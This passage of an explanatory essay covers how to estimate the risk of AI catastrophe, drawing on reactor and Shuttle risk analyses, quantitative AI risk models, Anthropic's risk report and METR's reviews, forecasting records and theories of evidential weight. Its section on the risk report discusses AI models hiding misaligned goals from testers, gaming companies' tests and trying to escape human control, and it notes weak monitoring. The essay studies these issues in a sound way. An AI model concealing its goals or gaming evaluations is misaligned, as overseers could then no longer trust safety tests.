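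Designers have since calculated much lower risks for newer reactors, such as about 1 in 2 million per year for Westinghouse's AP1000. Too few AP1000s have been built to test this figure, but the record of older reactors provides a rate to use if the calculation is flawed. If there is a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and the risk in that case is the historical rate of 1 in 4,000, the total risk is about 1 in 330,000 per year. This is six times the calculated risk, though still much lower than the historical rate. Nobody can do the same for an AI catastrophe, because there is no historical rate to use.

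### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. He found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

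The shuttles flew 135 times, and two were lost with everyone aboard, which is about 1 in 68. The chance of losing at least two was 39% if the engineers' figure was right, and about one in a million if the managers' figure was right. The managers' argument was almost certainly flawed. Anyone who had given that possibility even a 1% chance, and used the engineers' figure for that case, would have estimated the risk at 1 in 9,000 per flight.

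The engineers may have been too optimistic as well. In 2011 NASA analysts re-estimated the risk using what they had learned over the whole program, and put it at around 1 in 10 for the early flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones. The first 24 flights all came back safely. At a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of that was only 8%, but the engineers could not have known how lucky they had been.

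Using the managers' number against quantitative risk analysis isn't entirely fair. They hadn't worked it out from the parts that could fail, and Feynman complained that they had ignored the people who knew those parts. The example also comes from an investigation into a disaster. A low estimate followed by 30 years without a disaster doesn't get investigated, so famous cases will tend to be underestimates.

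Unlike the shuttle forecast, which was much too optimistic, an analysis by General Electric early in the Apollo program was much too pessimistic. It gave less than a 5% chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home, but six of the seven attempted landings succeeded and all seven crews returned. NASA's leaders had disliked the analysis and largely gave up such calculations, which helps explain why the shuttle's managers had no proper estimate.

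AI researchers could object that the Challenger engineers had objective probabilities, while nobody has them for AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the difference is one of degree, since the engineers also lacked large statistical trials and had to use expert judgment. That is true, but the difference is large, because the engineers could inspect rubber seals damaged on earlier flights and knew which failure they feared.

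### How quantitative AI risk models work

Some researchers are now adapting the reactor engineers' methods to AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a process that they developed mainly for cyberattacks:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the risk, by combining types of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt gets through every stage, and the damage if it does.
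3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who use little or no AI.
4. Choose measurable indicators of what AI adds, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skills.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change at a given score. They give a most likely value and a range.
6. Have a computer draw a random value from each range, multiply the values and repeat this many times.

The result is a distribution of possible losses, from which the analysts can calculate, for example, the probability that damage will exceed $1 billion in a year.

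Here is a simple version with invented numbers. Without AI, 100 attackers each make five attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected loss is $10 million a year. With AI, 150 attackers each make ten attempts a year, 4% succeed, and each success does $1.2 million of damage. No quantity has more than doubled, but the expected loss rises to $72 million a year. A model like this can reveal a combined effect that testing one skill at a time would miss, and it shows which quantity to target. For example, better defenses that brought the success rate back to 2% would halve the loss.

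In September 2026, Jackson, Raman and nine colleagues published *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the results of a workshop with 22 experts on what such models leave out. Murray was one of them, so some of the criticism comes from people who build the models. The paper warns that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk. Analysts can model just a few of the ways AI could cause harm, so the total omits the rest. This matters more for declaring a system safe than for comparing two safety measures. If the modeled scenarios carry a 1% risk and account for a third of the danger, the real risk is about 3%, but nobody knows the actual share.

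Most of the models also treat their quantities as independent. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Such links usually make a chain of steps more likely than the model's estimate. But ten quantities form 45 pairs, and experts who struggle to estimate the quantities will find the links between them even harder to estimate.

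Other omissions could make the result too high or too low. The models describe a fixed attack on a fixed defense, but real attackers and defenders respond to each other within hours. Test scores measure what an AI system can do, but not how often anyone would use it to do harm. Some analysts use AI models in place of scarce experts, which is circular when the question is how dangerous AI is. The third step requires knowing how much damage criminals would do without AI, which will become harder to find out as they adopt it.

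Nobody can check these models against past catastrophes, so Jackson and colleagues suggest checking individual parts of a model, testing which inputs affect the answer most, and building several models with different assumptions. Agreement among the models is reassuring only to the extent that their builders didn't make the same mistake. Adding detail won't necessarily help, because a detailed model with poorly supported inputs can look more accurate than a simple one while being less reliable.

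### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

AI companies also have to judge whether to trust their own analysis. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed, among other dangers, whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody intended. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to a security blogger's guide, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

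The argument is a chain of claims stated in words instead of numbers. One is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behavior everywhere. Anthropic supports this claim with four lines of evidence, each of which it considers weaker on its own: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behavior, the way it trained these models, and its tests of them. If each line had a 30% chance of missing a badly misaligned model, and they failed independently, all four would miss it 0.8% of the time. But if models can hide their goals from testers, the tests may fail, and so may the lessons drawn from earlier models, which passed similar tests. If all four lines always failed together, they would miss the misaligned model 30% of the time.

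In October, the evaluation group METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than readers would suppose.

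The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic did neither, and that they made only minor changes after its comments.

METR's two conclusions can both be true. Suppose that, before testing, a model has a 2% chance of being dangerously misaligned. The tests find nothing, and they never give false alarms. The table shows the chance that remains, depending on the share of dangerous models the tests would catch. The second row is for a later model that starts at 30%.

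| Chance before testing | After a clean result, if tests catch 95% | After a clean result, if tests catch 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 30% | 2.1% | 28% |

A company that uses the weak tests and calls the first model safe will be right 98% of the time, but almost entirely because the danger was low to begin with, so being right is little evidence that the tests are good. The same tests would probably find nothing wrong with the second model either, and the company could write nearly the same report about it.

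The formula for flawed arguments gives the same answer. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if Anthropic's argument is sound, and the argument has a 40% chance of being flawed. While the models are too weak to do much harm, the risk if it is flawed might be only 0.5%, for a total of 0.26%. If more capable models raise that 0.5% to 20%, the total becomes about 8%, even though the argument is no more likely to be flawed. METR gave no such numbers, but its reason for agreeing with Anthropic will stop applying once models are capable enough.

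In November, METR reached a similarly mixed conclusion about another section, this time with much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from AI doing AI research was low for the models of July 15, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

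An argument of this kind has already turned out to be flawed. The same blogger reports that Anthropic had to revise an earlier rating, for help with known chemical and biological weapons, after discovering a gap in one of its automated filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Nothing in the blogger's account suggests that the gap harmed anyone, so the earlier conclusion may have been right too.

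Readers of such reports would benefit most from knowing what share of dangerous models the tests catch. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to escape human control, and that training may just teach models to do well on the companies' tests. Researchers can roughly estimate the share caught by training some models to secretly misbehave and counting how many a separate team of testers catches. A clean result is stronger evidence of safety if the testers catch nine out of ten than if they catch one, but only if models that become dangerous by accident are about as easy to catch as those made dangerous on purpose.

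## Checking estimates against what has happened

The shuttle's managers and engineers disagreed about a risk that could later be measured from its flight record. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe can't be checked that way, but many of the same forecasters made smaller predictions, some of which can now be checked. Most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. There is much less evidence on how well they predict harm from AI, which matters more for estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

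### The 38 resolved questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, green technology and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI progress that happened.

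| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. How strongly this favors the experts depends on whether the four results count as separate surprises. If they were independent, the superforecasters gave all four together a chance of about 1 in 32,000 and the experts gave them 1 in 500, which favors the experts by 65 to 1. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is closer to 24.6 to 9.7, or about 2.5 to 1.

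Both groups made the opposite mistake on green technology, overestimating its progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 600,000, but the machines captured 10,000.

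The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better forecasts on AI may therefore come partly from a general expectation that technology moves fast. On questions in their own fields, experts were about as accurate overall as superforecasters. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would rank at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

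Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Such rules do well on questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that don't happen, and many of the questions were of these kinds. The no-change rule is a poor guide to catastrophes, though, because it gives all of them a probability of zero.

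The median of participants' forecasts improved on the typical individual's by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend.

### Accuracy and worry about extinction

The institute also checked whether participants who forecast more accurately gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

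The tournament doesn't support using either general forecasting skill or success at predicting recent AI progress to choose between individual forecasters' risk estimates. Skeptics sometimes argue that low estimates of extinction risk deserve more trust because good forecasters give them, while worried people sometimes argue that the people who foresaw recent AI progress are the ones who fear it.

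The accuracy results also weaken an earlier reason to trust the low figures, which was that the participants who best predicted other participants' answers gave lower probabilities of extinction from AI. If that skill reflected better judgment about the world, the participants who were most accurate about real events should also have given lower probabilities, but they didn't.

A correlation near zero does not rule out a modest link. With 169 participants, chance alone would often produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Luck in the scores also makes a real link look weaker. If luck accounts for three-quarters of the variation in people's accuracy on 38 questions, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would show up as only 0.15, which would be hard to distinguish from zero. The questions also mixed AI with subjects such as hydrogen prices, and someone who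 forecasts one well may not forecast the other well.

Even a strong correlation would have been only indirect evidence about the distant future. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030 and should separate the groups better. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

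A separate survey tested people who were much more worried than the typical superforecaster. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts by 421 people, most of them recruited through a newsletter and posts on X. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job better and more cheaply than people would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on two AI benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They predicted a top score of 62% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and 88% on a programming test, but the best models scored 82% and 81%, respectively.

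So this group feared AI but didn't generally exaggerate what it would soon be able to do. Within the group, people who expected such AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

### Timelines since the tournament

Forecasts continued to underestimate AI progress after mid-2025. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd (2026) reviews this and other forecasts from the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that experts also underestimated it, and that company leaders were usually a little too optimistic. Developments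 the leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

Todd includes his own wrong forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and that it would score 97% in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. In 2016, 352 experts gave ranges of dates for various AI milestones, each meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true date. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that the experts had missed only once by the time the essay appeared, when AI took longer than they expected to beat people at the video game Angry Birds. Wide ranges are easier to get right, though, and the essay rates the forecasts less highly after considering a 2022 follow-up survey.

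The institute's expert panel has since raised its forecast of AI's effect on society somewhat. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, repeated a question from summer 2025 about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Respondents used a ten-level scale devised by Nate Silver, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people's forecasts barely changed, but about 15% raised theirs by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one.

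The panel also gave an 80% chance that most of its members will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100, the experts' figures imply a 50% chance by about 2057. The panel hadn't answered this question before, so these dates don't show whether its timelines have shortened.

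Its shorter-term forecasts soon began to look too low. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. By May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of an Anthropic model.

The largest recent revision came from the AI Futures Project, whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* describes AI automating its own development and becoming superintelligent in 2027. The project's forecasters have since moved their dates both earlier and later. According to FutureSearch, a company that worked on the forecasts, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo pushed back his median date for AI that codes better than the best engineers to 2029 during 2025, and Eli Lifland pushed his back to about 2032. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland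 and Kokotajlo 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Most other forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred.

On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their dates for a "superhuman AI researcher" sharply forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect one in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI that a company would choose, with no human researchers, over a team of the world's best researchers with no AI. Kokotajlo, who had been the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029.

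Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculate that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. But METR wouldn't be surprised if the true overall rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, so this comparison depends heavily on an uncertain measurement at one company.

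*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of recent changes to forecasts but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he writes that many people were reacting to the METR report and should have updated months earlier. When several forecasters revise their dates because of the same report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report.

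### From faster progress to higher risk

The expert panel's conditional forecasts allow a rough test of whether people who underestimated AI progress also underestimated the risk. The median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

Suppose a forecaster accepts those figures and gives rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress 80%. Her risk estimate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%. After two years of surprises, she raises the chance of rapid progress to 60%, and her estimate nearly doubles to 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 5% = 3.4%, so the inference holds for her. The proportional effect is slightly larger in the near term. The panel's figures for 2030 are 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress, so the same change raises her 2030 estimate from 0.26% to 0.63%.

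Even if she were certain of rapid progress, her estimate of the risk by 2050 would rise to only 5%. Anyone who gives a much higher figure for the same event must think powerful AI would be more dangerous than the panel does, or expect progress beyond what the rapid scenario describes.

The calculation keeps the 1% and 5% fixed, but the surprises might change those too. If progress is fast because AI systems are doing the research, people may have less time to check their work. Raising the 5% to 10% would bring the forecaster's total to 6.4%. But if she expected systems as capable as today's to do more damage than they have, she might think people handle powerful AI better than she feared. Lowering the 5% to 2.5% would bring her total to 1.9%, almost back where it started. She can't tell which correction to make just from having been wrong about the speed of progress.

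The two scenarios also leave out some possibilities. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That could be earlier and more extreme than the panel's rapid scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best people by 2030. If they are right, even the 5% estimate may describe a milder future. Progress could also fall between slow and rapid, and splitting the probability of that outcome between the two scenarios assumes that risk rises steadily with speed.

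When the panel answered in May and June 2026, it already knew about some of the surprises, such as the olympiad gold of 2025. Its overall median of 2% by 2050 is consistent with about a 25% chance of rapid progress, if only the two scenarios are possible. A reader who wants to correct the 2% should therefore use only evidence from after the survey, such as METR's November estimate.

Faster AI progress does little to change some skeptics' estimates of catastrophe. The skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration already expected AI to outperform people at nearly all important mental work by 2100. Their low estimates came largely from doubts about what would happen after that, and high scores on mathematics tests don't settle those doubts.

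### The record on harms

A better test would compare forecasts of harm with the harm that followed. Epoch AI came close in some of its questions by asking whether OpenAI would raise its own danger ratings for its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three during 2025.

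The 30% was too low mainly because many forecasters doubted that AI could give meaningful help to people with only basic training. Epoch AI adds that superforecasters and biology experts made the same mistake in another study. But these ratings describe what a model could help someone do, not how many attacks have happened, and three ratings by one company are a small sample. A fourth question, about persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category.

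Forecasts of AI's effects on society have sometimes been too high. The same group expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. Some of those who gave the highest forecasts had expected job losses and safety fears to cause a surge of concern.

Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) has settled five predictions and counts four as failures, including Hinton's. Three of the other four also claimed that AI would advance or spread faster than it did. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its failure rate is weak evidence about careful forecasters, but Hinton's prediction that a whole profession would become obsolete should still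 count against him. Most forecasters did better on the economy as a whole. Todd writes that he and most others expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and there haven't been any.

In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, partly for fear that people would use it to mass-produce misleading news. It released the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. This counts against the idea that the danger was immediate. But the warning is harder to score than a missed benchmark, because OpenAI gave no probability or deadline, and because holding the model back may have prevented some misuse.

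A forecast that leads people to act is hard to check afterwards. If experts warn of a 20% risk and companies then fix the weakness behind it, a harmless year doesn't show that the experts were wrong. But a forecaster who credits prevention should be able to name what people did and explain why it would have worked.

Some of these harm forecasts were too high and others too low, and there are too few to estimate an average error. Most are about ratings, opinion or jobs, and none shows how well anyone can forecast deaths caused by AI, let alone a catastrophe.

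A better test will be possible in late 2030, using MIT FutureTech's Delphi study. Its experts gave 18 of 24 risks an average chance of at least 10% of causing catastrophic harm within five years under business as usual, and gave each of the other six more than 5%. Adding these chances gives the expected number of risks that will cause such harm, which is at least 2.1, even though the risks overlap. If none does, and companies and governments have carried on much as before, that will be some evidence that the experts were too pessimistic. On their estimates, the chance that none does is at most about 11% if the risks are independent, but it could be much higher if they tend to occur together.

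Forecasts of cybercrime losses can be checked sooner, because the FBI publishes a new figure for reported losses every year. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects losses of $25 billion in 2026 and $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow, and $31 billion and $70 billion if it is rapid. Reported losses doubled between 2022 and 2025, from $10.3 billion to nearly $21 billion, and two more doublings at that pace would bring them to more than $80 billion in 2031. The panel therefore expects growth to slow even if AI advances rapidly. It may be right, since losses can't keep doubling forever, but individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a rule that extended the trend.

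## Saying how strong the evidence is and acting on the number

A few more years of FBI figures will show how far to trust the panel on cybercrime, but there will be no such test of its 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. To a minister who reads both forecasts, the two numbers look equally solid, because a probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it.

### Evidential weight

In *The Weight of Arguments* (1921), a chapter of his *Treatise on Probability*, the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the balance of the evidence, which determines the probability, from the amount of relevant evidence, which he called its weight. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but Keynes thought it always adds weight. He wasn't sure how much the idea mattered.

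Differences in the strength of evidence are easiest to see when people can repeat a test. Suppose one tester gives an AI agent ten tasks and it breaks a security rule in one of them. Another tester gives it 1,000 tasks and it breaks the rule in 100. Both testers estimate the rate at 10%.

| Record so far | Estimate | After one more violation | After one more clean task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 18.2% | 9.1% |
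| 100 in 1,000 | 10% | 10.1% | 9.99% |

After one violation in ten tasks, another violation would nearly double the estimate, but after 100 in 1,000 it would hardly change it. The shorter record also rules out much less. If the true rate were 30%, ten tasks would still produce no more than one violation about 15% of the time. If the true rate were 13%, 1,000 tasks would produce 100 or fewer violations less than 1% of the time.

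Weight doesn't affect a bet on the next task. Both testers should pay $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if the agent breaks the rule. But weight does affect whether they should run more tests first. If the company withdraws any agent whose estimated rate is above 15%, one more task could change the decision for the tester with the short record but not for the other.

New evidence can also show that we had less relevant evidence than we thought. *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments* describes this objection, which Jochen Runde raised against Keynes. If the tester discovers that the agent recognized 990 of the 1,000 tasks as tests, she has learned something, but she now has only ten tasks that show how it behaves when it thinks nobody is watching. Keynes's definitions also had trouble with evidence that leaves the probability unchanged, such as another 1,000 tasks with 100 violations.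 O'Donnell (1992) shows that a simple addition to the definitions lets such evidence count, as it should.

Forecasters can indicate how strong the evidence behind a probability of AI catastrophe is by saying how much particular findings would change their estimate. They can't measure that strength by counting outcomes, because the next century will happen only once. The expert panel's estimate of 2% by 2050 falls to 1% if AI progress is slow and rises to 5% if it is rapid, and a reader can learn a lot from those two additional estimates about how firm the 2% is.

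Low weight is easy to confuse with low probability. Keynes later wrote in his *General Theory* that it would be foolish to attach great weight to "very uncertain" matters. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) points to his footnote, where he explains that he didn't mean "very improbable". People who call AI extinction too uncertain to worry about may be confusing the two.

### Ranges of credences

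Some philosophers think that when the evidence is thin, a rational person should have a range of credences instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares that person's view to a committee in which each member has an exact credence that fits the evidence. For a coin that has landed heads in half of several hundred tosses, every member gives heads about 50%. For a coin that could be biased in any way, the members range from 0% to 100%. Someone limited to one number would probably say 50% for both coins.

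The philosopher Adam Elga gives an odder example. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Anyone who gives an exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems to be claiming more than anybody could know.

A range can also come from exact inputs. If two steps toward a catastrophe have probabilities of 60% and 70%, and nobody knows how they are related, the probability that both happen can be anything from 30% to 60%. Multiplying the probabilities to get 42% assumes that the steps are independent.

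Ranges of probability can explain choices that otherwise look irrational. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 problem, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the opposite. If their credence in blue is a range from 0% to 67%, they may prefer bets with known odds. They might also suspect that whoever is offering the bets has rigged the urn.

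The theory has its own problems. If the committee's members range from 0% to 100%, evidence never narrows that range. A finding that is five times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't moves a member at 10% to 36%, but the members at 0% and 100% don't move, and the others are still spread out between them. A range of 1% to 50% would move to about 5% to 83%, but someone has to justify the 1% and the 50%.

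Learning something can also turn a precise credence into a vague one, an effect philosophers call dilation. Roger White's example uses a claim you know nothing about. A friend writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, with whichever is true on the heads side. The friend then paints over the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. Before the toss, your credence in heads is 50%. The coin lands with the claim facing up, so it landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. Your credence in the claim ranges from 0% to 100%, so your credence in heads now does too. The same would have happened if the denial had landed face up.

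This looks absurd, because you seem to have learned nothing about heads from the toss. Defenders reply that every committee member has updated correctly and that the members only disagree about what the result means. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion are rational under a much broader class of theories, so dilation isn't a special defect of ranges.

Elga's own objection is that using a range can lead you to turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose you know nothing about a coin, and someone offers you two bets in turn. One wins $15 on tails and loses $10 on heads, and the other does the reverse, so taking both guarantees $5. If your probability for heads is a range from 0% to 100%, you could consider each bet optional and refuse both. Other philosophers pointed out that some decision rules for ranges forbid refusing both, and Elga acknowledged this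 in an erratum, but those rules give strange advice in other cases.

The width of a range doesn't measure the weight of the evidence either. A jury can hear days of testimony and still be left with a wide range because two reliable witnesses contradict each other. Still, a range is an honest way to report that the evidence doesn't support a single number, and it can be enough to make a decision when every figure in it leads to the same choice.

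### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests a different way to separate what experts know from what they don't. The paper's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side in six has a star, so the evidence that a roll will show a star is 17%, which Lohn calls the belief in a star. Two sides have no star, so the chance of rolling one is at most 67%, which is the plausibility. The gap between the two numbers is ignorance. If someone insists on a probability, you might say 33%, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

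Lohn proposes that experts divide 100% between certainty that an AI catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance. Belief is C, plausibility is 1 − N, and probability is C ÷ (C + N). Two experts can therefore give the same probability, such as 0.25, while reporting very different amounts of ignorance.

| | Expert with full information | Expert with almost none |
|---|---|---|
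| Certainty of catastrophe (belief) | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | 0.75 | 0.003 |
| Ignorance | 0 | 0.996 |
| Plausibility | 0.25 | 0.997 |
| Probability | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Two groups can also give very different probabilities while having the same belief in catastrophe. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the concerned group initially gave existential catastrophe a probability 250 times as high as the skeptics did. Lohn shows that both groups could have had a belief in catastrophe of 0.0005, if the skeptics had strong evidence against it (0.4995) and the concerned group had almost none (0.0015). They would then disagree only about how strong the evidence against catastrophe is. Nobody asked the groups for these numbers, so this is only a possibility. Lohn thinks their arguments suggest that their beliefs did differ.

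The formula for probability leaves out ignorance, so an expert with a belief of 0.001 in catastrophe and no evidence against it would have a probability of 0.001 ÷ 0.001, or 100%. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would avoid this, but it would raise the probability for the expert with almost no information from 25% to 49.9%. When nearly everything is ignorance, the probability depends mostly on the convention for dividing it up.

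Combining experts' beliefs requires just as much care. Lohn takes two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's belief is ignorance, neither has evidence against catastrophe, and their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to safety, their beliefs conflict. Dempster's rule, a standard method, discards the conflict and gives a belief of 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance and gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. The combined belief can therefore range from 3% to 32%, depending on the rule and how the remainder is treated. Experts on AI aren't independent, so neither rule suits them, and Lohn recommends a kind of geometric averaging for such cases.

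If a government office asked the expert with almost no information for her view and published only her belief of 0.001, most readers would think she gives catastrophe a one-in-a-thousand chance. She would have said 25% if asked for a probability. Her belief that there will be no catastrophe is only 0.003, which the published figure would not show. Lohn sees the familiar vocabulary as an advantage because policymakers can start using it immediately, but here it would falsely reassure them.

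Publishing only the plausibility of 0.997 would mislead people in the other direction. Lohn expects "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" may motivate more aggressive policy, but a plausibility near 100% may mean only that nobody has much evidence against the claim. The office should publish all three parts, or just quote the expert as saying "about 25%, but I have almost no evidence either way".

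Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These questions are useful even to someone who never uses his formulas. He concedes that the answers may be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have had less practice giving them.

### How a credence should change over time

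When evidence is thin, a credence may move a long way, but its holder shouldn't expect it to rise or fall on average. The tester who has seen one violation in ten tasks puts the chance of a violation on the next task at 10%. Her estimate therefore has a 10% chance of rising to 18.2% and a 90% chance of falling to 9.1%, which averages 10%. She will probably lower her estimate after the next task, but she has no reason to lower it now, because the possible rise, though less likely, is much larger than the possible fall.

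Carlsmith applies this rule to the probability of an AI catastrophe. If a forecaster expects that, on average, seeing more powerful AI will make her more worried, she should already be more worried. Suppose she puts the probability of catastrophe at 1%, but thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will be doing most AI research by 2030, and that she would raise her estimate to 5% if that happened. Her estimate today should be at least 0.6 × 5%, or 3%.

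The rule also implies that people should think any credence they hold has at most a 1 in x chance of ever growing x times larger. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% should see at most a 50% chance of ever raising it to 2%, and at most a 10% chance of ever raising it to 10%. The same limit applies to pessimists, so someone who gives humanity a 1% chance of survival should be at least 90% sure of never raising that to 10%.

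Carlsmith's own 5% estimate failed this test. He had given a 65% chance that the dangerous kind of AI would be possible by 2070, so his estimate implied a risk of about 8% if it arrived. But when he imagined facing machines that outdo people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more worried than that. Abstract dangers hadn't felt real to him.

A later estimate isn't always more accurate, though. A nervous flyer knows she will think a crash more likely once she is in her seat, but she shouldn't raise her estimate now because of that. People also shouldn't keep an old estimate just to look consistent. If someone whose estimate was 0.1% finds good reason to raise it to 10%, the earlier figure may have been a mistake.

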